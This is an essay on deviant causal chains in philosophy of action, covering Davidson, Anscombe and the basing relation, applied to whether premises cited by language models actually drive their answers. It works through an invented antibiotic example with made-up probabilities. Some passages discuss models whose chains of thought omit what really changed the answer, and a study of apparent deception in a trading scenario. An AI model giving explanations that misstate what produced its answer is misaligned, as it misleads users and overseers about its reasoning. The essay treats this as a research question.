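# Deviant causal chains in language models: when a premise changes an answer without being the reason for it

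## Reasons that justify, reasons that move, and causes

In the philosophy of action, a deviant causal chain is a sequence of events in which something that would justify an act causes it, but the agent does not act for that reason. The best-known example is Donald Davidson's climber, who is so unnerved by his wish to drop his partner that he loosens his grip. Philosophers have mostly discussed such chains in people, but they may also occur in language models. A model can cite a fact from the question as its reason for an answer, and give a different answer when that fact is removed. Even so, the fact may have affected the answer through something other than its relevance, such as the position of the sentence in the text.

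### Justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons

Suppose Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and she tells Parliament so. But she introduced it to help her husband's company, which makes low-sugar drinks. The case, apart from the speech to Parliament, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in 2024.

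A consideration is a proposition that may count for or against an act or an answer. One consideration is that the tax will reduce obesity. Because this does favour the tax, it is a justifying reason (many philosophers say "normative reason"). The Chancellor's motivating reason, the consideration for which she acts, is that the tax will benefit her husband's company, which gives her, as Chancellor, no justification. An honest Chancellor could have given the same speech while acting for the justifying reason.

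An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the act occurred, whether or not the agent acted on it. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, which is his motivating reason because it is what he broods on. She has been faithful, so he has no justifying reason, even if infidelity could justify murder. A spectator who knows she is innocent explains the killing by the fact that Othello *believes* her unfaithful, a fact that plays no part in his deliberation. An explanatory reason can have even less to do with what the person had in mind. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey article, gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them.

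Most people's motives are less neat than the Chancellor's. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone hoovers early in the morning because there will be no time later and also because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Or the person sees both advantages and acts on only one of them. The behaviour would look the same to an onlooker in either case. The noise may also disturb a considerate neighbour. The person who hoovers anyway may have taken that into account, but does not act *for* that reason. A consideration can therefore play a part in a decision without being a reason for which the person made it.

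### Davidson's argument of 1963

What makes it true that the person hoovered for one of those reasons and not the other? Davidson's answer, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), went against the prevailing view. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein held that to give someone's reason is to show how the act fits a larger pattern of sensible behaviour, and that this has nothing to do with causes, which belong to science and its laws.

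Davidson began with what he called a primary reason, which pairs a "pro attitude" (a want, a sense of duty, a taste, a passing urge) with a belief that the act is of the kind the attitude favours. A man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. The same movement alerts a prowler outside, whom he doesn't know about. This is one event with several descriptions, and the man's reason makes sense of it as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler.

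Davidson argued that an agent may have a want and a belief that make an act reasonable, and may perform the act, but not because of that want and belief. They would justify the act equally well whether or not they moved him, so the justification cannot distinguish the two cases. It leaves out that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and Davidson took this "because" to be causal. His opponents could include the "because" in their idea of justification, but then they had to explain it, and he thought that appealing to patterns and contexts did not do so.

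In the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) rests the argument mainly on the lack of any real alternative. On that reading, it is an inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Some critics have questioned its starting point, that people can have two reasons and act on only one. This doubt has some force in the hoovering case, since even the person hoovering may not know which reason they acted on. It has much less force in the Chancellor's case, because she would have dropped the tax had her husband sold the company.

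Wittgenstein's followers also objected that reasons and acts are conceptually connected, while a cause must be distinct from its effect. Davidson replied that how people describe two events does not settle whether they are distinct. A patient's pain can be described as "what the dentist's drilling caused", but the drilling and the pain are still two things. He answered the demand for laws in a similar way. No strict law connects ice on a road with a skidding car under those descriptions. But on his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, some law covers the same two events under another description, and the ice caused the skid however one describes it.

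Davidson's 1963 paper gives only a necessary condition: if someone acts for a reason, the reason causes the act. As Speaks points out, a full account must add that the reason causes the act *in the right way*, and then say what the right way is. Davidson also granted that people usually know their own reasons without looking for evidence, but that on rare occasions evidence, even public evidence, may show them to be wrong. A sincere statement of one's reason is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of it.

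Davidson's primary reasons are mental states, but few philosophers now accept that motivating reasons are mental states. Jonathan Dancy objects that it must be possible to act for a good reason. The good reason for the sugar tax is a fact about children's health, not a mental state of the Chancellor's. On the more common view, her reason is what she believes, not her believing it. Davidson's argument still applies on this view, since what she believes still has to make a difference to what she does.

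### The basing relation

Answering a question is more like forming a belief than like hoovering, and epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, draw the same distinction for beliefs. Suppose two jurors hear evidence that clears the defendant, and both come to believe he is innocent. The first believes it because of the evidence, while the second ignores the evidence and believes it because of a horoscope. Both have the same good grounds, but only the first juror's belief is based on them. The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on some reason for the believer to be justified. The second juror's belief is unjustified, even though he has good grounds for it.

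Most analyses of basing are causal, requiring the reason to produce or sustain the belief in an appropriate way. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several competitors. On the doxastic account, basing depends on whether the reason seems to the believer to be a good one. On the dispositional account, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the believer would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On another view, basing depends on what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. This view has trouble with the horoscope reader, who might well recite the evidence if challenged, because it sounds better than citing her horoscope.

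Keith Lehrer's 1971 example suggests instead that a belief can rest on a reason that does not cause it. A lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client did not commit a certain murder. He then works through the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves it. He sees that the reasoning is sound, but the crime is so horrible, and he so wants the culprit found, that the reasoning could not convince him without the cards. Lehrer holds that it can still give the lawyer knowledge, even though it does not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because if the lawyer's belief comes solely from the cards, he does not know that the client is innocent. Marshall Swain tried to keep part of both positions by counting a reason as a basis if it *would* have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent and the person still held the belief. Goldman's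 reading seems more natural, and most of the later debate has been about what kind of causing is appropriate.

Belief and action can be treated together here. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, starts from a presumption that one account should cover both believing and acting for a reason, so if the first is causal, the second probably is too. Whether a language model believes or acts in the full sense is disputed, but we can ask of any process that takes in considerations and produces answers whether a given consideration contributed to the answer or was merely available.

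### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, engineers have fitted to a great mass of text. The text that a user submits, together with any instructions and documents that go with it, is the prompt. A sentence in the prompt that states a consideration is a premise. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic then alters these lists, so that what stands for one token comes to depend on the tokens before it. The result is a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores yield probabilities:

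P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probabilities add up to one. The software picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds. When the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

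Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model generates this text one token at a time, as it does the answer, and each token becomes part of the input for everything after it. The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer much as the prompt can.

A model cites a consideration when its output states the consideration as support for the answer. For example, a prompt describes a patient with a bacterial throat infection, mentions that she is allergic to penicillin, and asks whether to give her amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin, or azithromycin, which is not. The model replies "azithromycin, because the patient is allergic to penicillin". The same procedure produces both the answer and the explanation. The explanation comes after the answer in the text, so it cannot have caused the answer. A textbook would give the same explanation,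 so a model trained on textbooks would tend to produce it whatever had raised the probability of "azithromycin".

When the allergy appears in a chain of thought before the answer, it could have influenced the answer, but it need not have. Researchers have found chains of thought that leave out something in the prompt that changed the answer. Like the Chancellor's speech, the citation gives a good reason, but it would have been the same whether or not that reason led to the answer. The analogy is limited because the Chancellor knows about her husband's company and conceals it, while a model can give a misleading citation without concealing anything.

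### Counterfactual dependence

Nobody can rerun the Chancellor's morning with her unmarried and everything else the same, but an experimenter can do almost exactly that with a language model by running it again on the same prompt with one sentence changed.

An answer depends counterfactually on a premise if the answer would have been different, or less probable, had the premise been absent. Write x for the prompt, x′ for the prompt without the premise, and a for the answer. The size of the dependence is then

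D = P(a | x) − P(a | x′)

where P(a | x) is the probability of the answer given the prompt. Suppose that "azithromycin" has a probability of 0.95 when the prompt mentions the allergy and 0.15 when it does not. D is then 0.80, and the model's preferred drug changes as well. If the two figures were 0.95 and 0.90, the preferred drug would stay the same, and an experimenter who looked only at the final answer would miss the small effect that the premise had.

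If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the model gives it straight away, the experimenter can read its probability off directly. A chain of thought makes this harder. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every chain c that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(a | x, c)

No one can compute that sum, so experimenters run the model many times on each prompt and count how often each answer appears. If an answer appears in 90 of 100 runs with the premise and 40 of 100 without it, the answer clearly depends on the premise. A difference of five runs could easily be chance.

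It also matters whether the model writes a new chain of thought after the experimenter removes the premise. If the old chain stays in place, the model can still work from a line such as "she cannot take penicillins". Removing the premise may then seem to have no effect, even though the premise produced that line.

A premise can be taken away in several ways. Deleting the sentence also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. Replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length avoids most of that, but the new sentence may have some influence of its own. Reversing the premise, so that the record now shows that the patient has taken penicillin safely for years, adds evidence for the other side and so tends to give a larger result than deletion. A value of D means little unless one knows which of these comparisons produced it.

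A premise can influence an answer even when deleting it changes nothing. Suppose the prompt also states that the pharmacy has run out of amoxicillin. The allergy and the shortage may now each be enough for the answer, so that deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both would change the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on basing illustrates it with a five-legged table that stays up without its middle leg and also stays up on the middle leg alone. An experimenter who removes premises one at a time would report that the answer depends on neither, but would be wrong to infer that neither had any influence.

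Suppose the test is clearly positive, with a D of 0.80 for the allergy, and the explanation cites the allergy. On the dispositional account of basing, as Bondy describes it, this would nearly settle that the allergy was the reason for the answer, since the model no longer gives the answer once the allergy is removed. The causal account is stricter, because it allows a reason to cause a belief without the belief being based on it. The sentence the experimenter changed stated a fact about the patient, but it also contained the word "penicillin" and had a certain length and place in the prompt. Any of these could have contributed to the fall in probability, so even if the cited premise changed the answer, it may not have been the reason for it.

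## Davidson's climber and the problem of deviant causal chains

Ten years after arguing that reasons are causes, Davidson described the case that made this gap famous. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so badly that he loosens his hold. Yet Davidson says the climber may never have chosen to do so, or done it intentionally.

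Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham* describes the structure shared by the hardest cases of this kind. A mental state R gives the agent a reason to do A. R causes an intermediary N, and N causes a bodily movement M. The movement is of the right type, since it would have counted as doing A if N had not produced it. In Davidson's case, R is the climber's want together with his belief, N is his nervousness, and M is the opening of his hands. His hands would look the same whether this was an accident or a murder.

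The case is a counterexample to a simple and attractive claim, that an agent acts for a reason whenever the reason speaks for the act and also causes it. The argument has three premises:

1. The climber's want and belief speak in favour of loosening his hold.
2. They cause him to loosen it.
3. He does not loosen it for that reason.

If all three are true, the claim is false, so anyone who wants to keep it has to reject one of them.

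The first requires only a consideration in favour of letting go, even one heavily outweighed by the man's life, so it can hold even though so little could justify dropping him to his death. A climber who let go on purpose might do so for exactly this consideration. The example doesn't depend on wickedness. If the man on the rope is already dead and his weight is pulling the climber off the rock, the climber ought to let go, but nerves could still be what loosens the climber's grip.

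In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell argues against the second premise. He borrows from Stephen Yablo the idea that we should describe a cause in no more detail than the effect requires. When a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle, it does so because the triangle is red, not because it is scarlet. Similarly, McDonnell argues, the thought of wilfully harming someone makes the climber nervous, and the details about ropes and grips make no difference. So the detailed thought that matches what his hands did is not, strictly, the cause of his loosening his grip.

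McDonnell recognizes the problem that, by the same standard, hemlock did not cause Socrates' death, since other poisons would also have killed him. He therefore suggests that causal theorists add the standard to their account of action and leave open whether the climber's specific thought was a cause. This does not refute the second premise, and it may not exclude every such case. For example, a climber who once let a friend fall might be unnerved only by the thought of loosening a rope. That specific thought would be the cause at the right level of detail, but he still would not let go on purpose.

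The third premise is the hardest to doubt. Davidson's man at the light switch alerted a prowler without meaning to, but he did mean to turn on the light. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber did not mean to do what his hands did, however we describe it. On Davidson's own criterion, it follows that he did not act at all. His want explains why his grip loosened, but it is not his motivating reason.

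Davidson saw that adding another mental state would not solve the problem. If we required the climber's want and belief to cause a further want, to loosen his hold, we would still have to ask how they caused the second want and how it caused the loosening. Replacing wants with intentions does not help either. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, quotes Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention so upsets him that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass to the floor. Paul's general recipe for such cases is to find an intention that sets off an involuntary bodily response, and arrange things so that the response happens to be what the agent intended.

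### Deviance before and after the movement

A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. Davidson took an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

Philosophers call deviance basic or antecedential when the chain goes wrong between the agent's state of mind and the bodily movement, as with the climber, and non-basic or consequential when it goes wrong between the movement and its results, as with the gunman. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, illustrates both with one story. Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and intends to wave a hand in its face. In the basic version, she thinks of how violently the cat lashes out,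 her hand starts to shake, and the cat leaps down at the sight. In the non-basic version, she waves as she intended, but the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan before the cat has noticed her hand, and the fan frightens it off. She does not move the cat intentionally in either version, but in the second she does wave intentionally, just as the gunman intentionally pulls the trigger.

Whether the chain goes wrong inside or outside the body matters little. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless substance to cure his nausea. The pain of the clumsy injection makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The chain goes wrong inside him, but the case is of the same type as the one with the pigs.

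In Roderick Chisholm's 1966 example, a nephew wants to kill his uncle for the inheritance, and the thought agitates him so much that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His agitation comes before the driving, as the climber's nerves come before his slip, but the nephew is still driving intentionally. He does not kill his uncle intentionally, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. The case therefore belongs with the gunman's, even though it begins like the climber's.

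Consequential deviance looks easier to exclude, because we can usually compare what happened with the agent's plan. Jerome Shaffer proposed that someone who intentionally brings about an end must also intentionally bring about the means, which the nephew did not do. But actions rarely go exactly to plan. In Carl Ginet's example, a footballer shoots hard at goal and scores intentionally, although the goalkeeper's touch slightly changes the ball's path. Christoph Lumer's test, which Keil adopts, is whether the agent would have acted differently had he known what was going to happen. The footballer would have taken the same shot, while the gunman would presumably have aimed better.

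Lumer's test does not help with the climber. A callous climber might have been delighted to learn that his nerves were about to make him loosen his hold, and would have changed nothing. If he then let go out of nervousness, he would still not have dropped his partner on purpose.

### Dependence and reliability

Whether the climber keeps his hold depends counterfactually on his wish. Without it, he would have stayed calm and held on. We can apply the measure D to him as well as to a model's answer. Suppose he loses his hold on one climb in a thousand when he is calm, and on half of his climbs when he has the wish. D is then 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499. A murderer who deliberately lets go on half of the climbs when he has the wish, and loses his hold on one in a thousand otherwise, has the same D.

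The problem would remain even if the climber's nerves were perfectly reliable. If he loses his grip every time he has the wish, D rises to 0.999, but he still does not drop anyone on purpose. Similarly, a woman might blush whenever she wants to look modest, and look modest because she is blushing. Her want brings about what she wants every time, but she does not blush for that reason. Ginet and Lumer appeal to mechanisms that reliably match what the agent does to what he intends, but these cases show that reliability is not enough.

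Reliability matters to someone who knows about it. McDonnell sets aside the case of a climber who goes through this routine regularly, knowing how it will end. Such a climber could dwell on his wish in order to make his hands give way, and he would then drop his partner intentionally, through the same nerves and just as reliably. His reason leads him to dwell on the wish, because he has worked out what his nerves will do next.

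A causal chain can be perfectly reliable without being sensitive to what the agent has in mind. A defender of reliability could add this sensitivity as a further requirement, so that the climber's hands would have to have tightened if he had wanted to tighten them. Nerves would fail this test because they would have loosened his grip whatever he wanted.

### "In the right way"

Davidson answered that the want and the belief must cause the act "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. When he wrote "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", he had thought it possible to describe the right way without relying on the idea of acting intentionally. By "Intending" (1978), he called his account of acting with an intention incomplete and unsatisfactory, but he kept it.

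He argued for this pessimism by supposing that someone replaced the phrase with conditions complete enough to exclude every deviant chain. An intentional act of a certain type would follow whenever those conditions held, so we would have a strict law of human behaviour, one that would not even need the word "cause". Davidson thought we have to speak of causes only where we lack detailed and accurate laws, and he called this talk of causes "a cloak for ignorance".

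If such a law were stated in terms of wants and beliefs, it would need clauses such as "and has no overriding want", and it is unclear how to tell that a want is overriding except by seeing that the person acts on it. Without such clauses, Davidson thought, the law would have to state its conditions in physical terms, or at least in terms of behaviour. He held on separate grounds that no strict laws connect the physical with the mental. We decide what a person wants and believes in the light of their other wants and beliefs, and partly by asking which it would be reasonable for them to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* also traces his doubts about spelling out the right way to his denial of strict laws of this kind.

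Davidson's argument assumes that an account of the right way for a reason to cause an action must have no exceptions. Physiologists describe how digestion normally works without a strict law of digestion, and the argument does not rule out a similarly loose description of how reasons normally lead to actions. Such a description would probably fail to exclude some deviant cases, and people could reasonably disagree about how much that matters.

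Keil defends the pessimism partly by examining others' attempts to solve the problem. Alvin Goldman added the condition that wants and beliefs must cause the act in their characteristic way, and left it to neurophysiologists to find out what that way is. Keil compares the difference between normal and deviant chains to that between a medicine's effects and its side effects. We don't want the side effects, but chemistry gives no basis for separating them from the other effects. Likewise, the climber's nervousness loosens his grip according to natural laws, just as calm would have kept it firm. Physiologists could look for what deviant chains have in common only after someone had identified those chains by asking what people did intentionally. Mele imagines agents whose motor system shuts down as soon as anything interferes with its normal guidance. Nervousness could not make such agents drop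 anyone, but Mele leaves open whether human beings are built like that.

Other proposals concern the chain itself. Myles Brand required that nothing come between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process, which also excludes many ordinary acts. John Searle required the intention to stay effective throughout, which the gunman cannot ensure once the bullet has left the gun. It sounds better to say that the climber has lost control or is not guiding his hands. Harry Frankfurt's account of action rests on guidance, and Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends that philosophers pursue it and stop trying to rescue causal theories. Keil, following John Bishop, objects that a causal theorist may not simply assume the notion of control, because control by an agent is part of what the theory is supposed to explain.

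Keil traces the problem to the fact that the world is more detailed than any plan. A real woman either has a mole on her right shoulder or doesn't, but if Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has one, there is no answer. Intentions have gaps of the same kind. The gunman's intention did not exclude the pigs, because he had never thought about them. He can say only afterwards that he didn't mean to do it like that. On Keil's account, a deviant chain deviates from the course of events that would have fitted this later, more specific statement of the intention. The causal theorist can't use the later statement, because a cause has to come before its effect.

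This account suits the gunman better than the climber, whose problem is not a gap in his plan. Keil also has to explain why the gunman can't change his mind when he sees the body. He answers that the gunman's state of mind beforehand already determined what he would have said if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs. If so, something about the gunman before he fired distinguished death by stampede from death by a bullet, and a causal theorist could try to build on it.

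Philosophers are still trying to work out what it takes for a mental state to cause an action in the right way. Schlosser requires the state to cause the movement in virtue of its content, while Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks each type of act has its own standard. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (Chen, 2025) examines the representations the brain uses to control movement. Paul surveyed the field in 2011 and found some of the proposals promising but none generally accepted.

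### Whether an unfinished causal theory explains anything

Some philosophers think a causal theory fails if it cannot specify the right way for reasons to cause an action. McDonnell holds that it must exclude, on principled grounds, all the deviant chains and only those. Barry quotes George Wilson, who thinks the failed attempts to specify the right way show a "global breakdown" of the project of reducing purposes to causes, and Scott Sehon, who draws much the same conclusion.

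Davidson is open to this complaint because he once made a similar one. In 1963 he faulted Wittgenstein's followers for leaving the "because" unexplained. Ten years later he said that reasons cause acts in the right way, and that nobody could explain what the right way was. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism but agrees that it leaves the theory with little to offer. Davidson picks out the reason that makes best sense of the act and calls it the cause, which Keil does not find very informative.

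Barry replies by separating two claims. The first is that explaining an act by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation. The second is that we can translate talk of purposes into talk that does not mention them. Deviant chains threaten the second claim, which a causal theorist need not accept and Davidson did not. By his own description, he had shown only that acting with an intention involves nothing beyond wants, beliefs, acts and the relations between them, and in particular no mysterious act of will.

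Barry's reply seems right but incomplete, and the charge that such a theory explains nothing is too strong. Suppose a cook wants a tasty stew and believes that sage would improve it, but the sage goes in because someone jogs his hand. He had a reason to add it, and the causal condition correctly implies that he did not add it for that reason. But the condition cannot distinguish the nervous climber from the murderer, because their wants and beliefs may be the same and may cause the same movement of the hands. To tell them apart, a causal theory needs an account of the right way for wants and beliefs to cause an action.

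### Deviance without efficient causes

Another response is to abandon the causal theory. Many who do so follow G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). On their view, an event is an intentional act because of the agent's knowledge of what he is doing, whatever caused the event. He has this knowledge without observing himself, and it gives the act its structure, since he knows that he is doing one thing in order to do another. Paul describes this in Aristotle's terms. An efficient cause brings a thing about, a formal cause makes it the kind of thing it is, and the agent's knowledge is the formal cause of the act. The climber is then no counterexample, because he can find out that he is letting go only by noticing it, and he has no knowledge of himself as loosening his hold to get rid of the weight.

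Paul argues that these theories have a deviance problem of their own, which she calls deviant formal causation. Her example comes from Anscombe. Two gardeners pump water into the cistern of a house where a gang of evil politicians lives, and each knows that the water is poisoned and that the politicians will drink it. One gardener wants to kill them so that another party will get in. The other does not care about that and just wants to earn his pay. They make the same movements and have the same knowledge of what they are doing, including that they are poisoning the household. If this knowledge makes an act the act it is, both have poisoned the politicians intentionally. Yet the second gardener seems only to foresee the poisoning as a side effect.

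Anscombe would look at how each man answers when asked why he is poisoning them. Paul replies that people often disown what they fully intended, so something must make the answer true. Perhaps the men reasoned differently, and the poison played no part in the indifferent gardener's thinking about his wages. But he knew about the poison when he decided to go ahead. He could truthfully say he was poisoning them to earn his pay, because he had to fill the cistern and there was no other water.

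Henry Sidgwick held that people intend everything they foresee as certain or probable. Anscombe thought this view obviously wrong. Paul doesn't, but accepting it would mean giving up the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects, which people rely on when they assign blame. The gardener's desires don't settle what he intends either. To be paid, the indifferent gardener only needs his employers to believe that he is filling the cistern, but actually filling it is surely not a side effect. He might even be a reluctant sadist who would enjoy the deaths but do nothing extra to cause them.

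Paul's own solution is to treat an intention as a practical commitment rather than a kind of belief. If the politicians switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the indifferent one would go on pumping. A causal theorist can say that the murderous gardener's commitment would cause that search.

The two gardeners show that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing is not enough to determine what he is aiming at. The climber poses a different problem, because both gardeners act and the question is which results they are aiming at, whereas the climber does not act at all. Paul's appeal to commitments would not solve his case, since he could be fully committed to dropping his partner and still be unnerved by that commitment. Paul does not claim to have solved this older problem. She thinks only that it is no reason to prefer Anscombe's approach,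 since "deviance plagues us all".

Barry objects more directly to Wilson and Ginet, who also reject causal theories. According to Ginet, a man does one thing in order to do another if, while doing the first, he intends to do the other by this very act. Barry describes Andy, a terrible basketball player who believes he is good at free throws. Andy flings the ball wildly, intending to score by that very throw, and it veers to the right. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, which starts a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Andy's throw meets Ginet's condition, but he has not scored intentionally.

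Ginet could accept this, because Andy did throw the ball in order to score. We can use Ginet's condition to identify what Andy was trying to do, but we need a further condition to determine whether he did it intentionally. In Barry's other example, a hypnotist makes a woman want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets will do it. She still seems to buy the tickets intentionally, even if not freely. Barry concedes that his opponents may have an answer to basic deviance. When Robyn's hand shakes from nerves, she probably does not intend that very shaking to move the cat.

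## How a premise can change a model's answer without being its reason

The climber's case has a counterpart in language models. In Schlosser's description, a mental state gives the climber a reason, but it also causes an intermediary, such as nervousness, which causes the movement. In the example of the patient who needs an antibiotic and is allergic to penicillin, the premise that she is allergic corresponds to the climber's want and belief, and the answer "azithromycin" corresponds to the opening of his hands. The internal route between them is whatever happens inside the model as the premise affects the answer. The chain is deviant if that route depends on something other than the allergy's bearing on the choice of drug. The premise then changes the answer, possibly to the one a good doctor would give, but the allergy is not the reason for it.

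A premise reaches a model's answer through many steps of arithmetic. Most of these steps don't prevent the premise from being the reason for the answer, even though no single multiplication is about what the premise says. Schlosser considered a similar objection about people, that countless events in nerves and muscles come between an intention and a movement. He replied that those events are how the intention produces the movement, described at a lower level, while nervousness belongs to the same everyday level as intentions and actions. Likewise, the intermediaries that should concern us in a model are those we could state alongside the premise, such as "the prompt contains a frightening word" or "this option came last".

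When a model writes a chain of thought, a premise affects the answer partly through that text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning a model had written for another, in 396 combinations, and then forced a choice. The action that went with the transplanted reasoning had a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was transplanted, and the action that went with the prompt only about 0.13 to 0.17. The written text had less influence once the model already strongly favoured an action.

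### Where the comparison breaks down

The climber does have the wish, but a model may react to the words "allergic" and "penicillin" without any internal state that stands for the fact that this patient is allergic. A closer human parallel would be a man who habitually opens his hands whenever he hears the word "weight". His partner on the rope, dying and beyond rescue, shouts that he must let go because the weight will kill them both. This is an excellent reason to let go, but he lets go only because he hears that word.

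A model could also represent the allergy correctly and still answer because of the wording. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* treats what a model represents and what influences its action as separate questions. Finding a representation of the allergy in the network would therefore not show that the answer came from it.

We also know that nervousness can rob people of control, but we have no familiar list of such causes for models. Researchers have to work out from a model's behaviour or internal states whether some step has broken the connection between the premise and the answer. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide a model's outputs at all, in which case there is no proper connection to break. But even if he is right, it matters to the patient whether the answer depends on the allergy or on the word "allergic".

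### Two models and one allergy

Suppose we ask two models whether a patient with a bacterial throat infection should take amoxicillin or azithromycin. The prompt says that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Both models reply "azithromycin, because the patient is allergic to penicillin". We then delete or replace the sentence about the allergy, and each time record the probability that each model answers azithromycin. The numbers are invented.

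| Sentence in the prompt | Does it favour azithromycin? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (deleted) | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The patient's brother is allergic to penicillin | No | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Tests have ruled out a penicillin allergy | No | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ampicillin once gave the patient hives and a swollen throat | Yes | 0.24 | 0.88 |

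Deleting the sentence lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20 in both models, so D is 0.70 for each. An experimenter who ran only this test would correctly conclude that both answers depend on the premise but could not tell the models apart.

The other sentences separate the wording from what it supports. The sentence about the brother's allergy keeps the important words but gives little or no reason to withhold amoxicillin from the patient, because it is about someone else. The test result also keeps the words but removes the reason to withhold the drug. The sentence about ampicillin mentions neither penicillin nor allergy, yet it gives a reason to withhold amoxicillin, because ampicillin is a kind of penicillin and hives with a swollen throat are typical signs of an allergic reaction.

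Model B's average probability for azithromycin is 0.89 in the two rows whose sentences favour the drug and 0.21 in the other three. Model A's averages are 0.57 and 0.65, so it gives the drug a slightly lower probability when the sentence favours it. If we instead group the rows by whether they mention penicillin together with "allergic" or "allergy", Model A averages 0.88 in the rows that do and 0.22 in the rows that don't, while Model B averages 0.44 and 0.54.

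The table has to include both kinds of change. If we tested only the ampicillin sentence, a model that recommended azithromycin to everyone would look as good as Model B. If we tested only the changes involving the brother and the tests, a model that recommended amoxicillin to everyone would look just as good. Real models seldom give such clear results, though researchers have measured effects of wording and position on their answers.

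Model A resembles the climber in the philosopher Bill Brewer's version of the example. She is exhausted, and realising that letting go would save her unnerves her so much that her grip loosens. Her letting go depends on her belief and desire, which do give her a reason to let go, but Brewer writes that the "reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant". Similarly, the premise in Model A states a reason and has an effect, but the fact that it states a reason seems to play no part in the effect.

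### Why Model B's results are not proof

Model B gives the right answer in all five rows, but so few rows are consistent with many explanations. Perhaps Model B learned a few more word patterns than Model A did. It might raise the probability of azithromycin when "the patient is allergic" comes just before "to penicillin", and also when "hives" appears near a word ending in "-cillin". To test this, we could tell it that the patient's hives and swollen throat cleared up on ampicillin. That is no reason to avoid amoxicillin, but a model with this pattern would still move towards azithromycin. Each further test like this rules out some patterns, but no number of tests rules out all of them. The remaining patterns do become more elaborate, and training is less likely to have produced them.

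Model B is more worrying because it is much closer to Davidson's climber than Model A is. Suppose it works out correctly in every row whether the patient is allergic, but any danger to a patient puts it into a general state of alarm that favours whichever option the question named last. The question asked about "amoxicillin or azithromycin", so the alarm leads to azithromycin. The allergy is the consideration, the alarm is the intermediary, and the answer happens to be the one the allergy supports. Model B's answers could match the table in all five rows. Reversing the order of the drugs would reveal the problem, because the model would then recommend amoxicillin to a patient whose allergy it had correctly registered.

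In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) makes the same general point about research on deception. He imagines a system that flips two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on inside information and the other to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not admit to doing so. This looks like deceit, but the system does not choose concealment for its effect on the user. Weighting the coins would make this result more common without making the system more deceitful.

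Model B's results are much better evidence than the coins, which land independently of each other. Its answer changes when the patient's allergy changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. This rules out the simple mechanism that explains Model A. Choosing among the remaining mechanisms requires more varied prompts or interventions on the model's internal states. Schlosser's requirement that a cause work through its content is one proposal about what to look for.

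### When the cited premise had no effect

Some cases look deviant and are not. Imagine another model that gives azithromycin a probability of 0.90 whether or not the prompt mentions the allergy, because it favours azithromycin for throat infections in general. When the allergy is there, it cites the allergy. The citation is misleading, but no deviant chain runs from the premise to the answer, because the premise did not influence the answer at all. (This assumes that nothing else in the prompt would have made up for the missing premise, as the pharmacy's shortage of amoxicillin would.)

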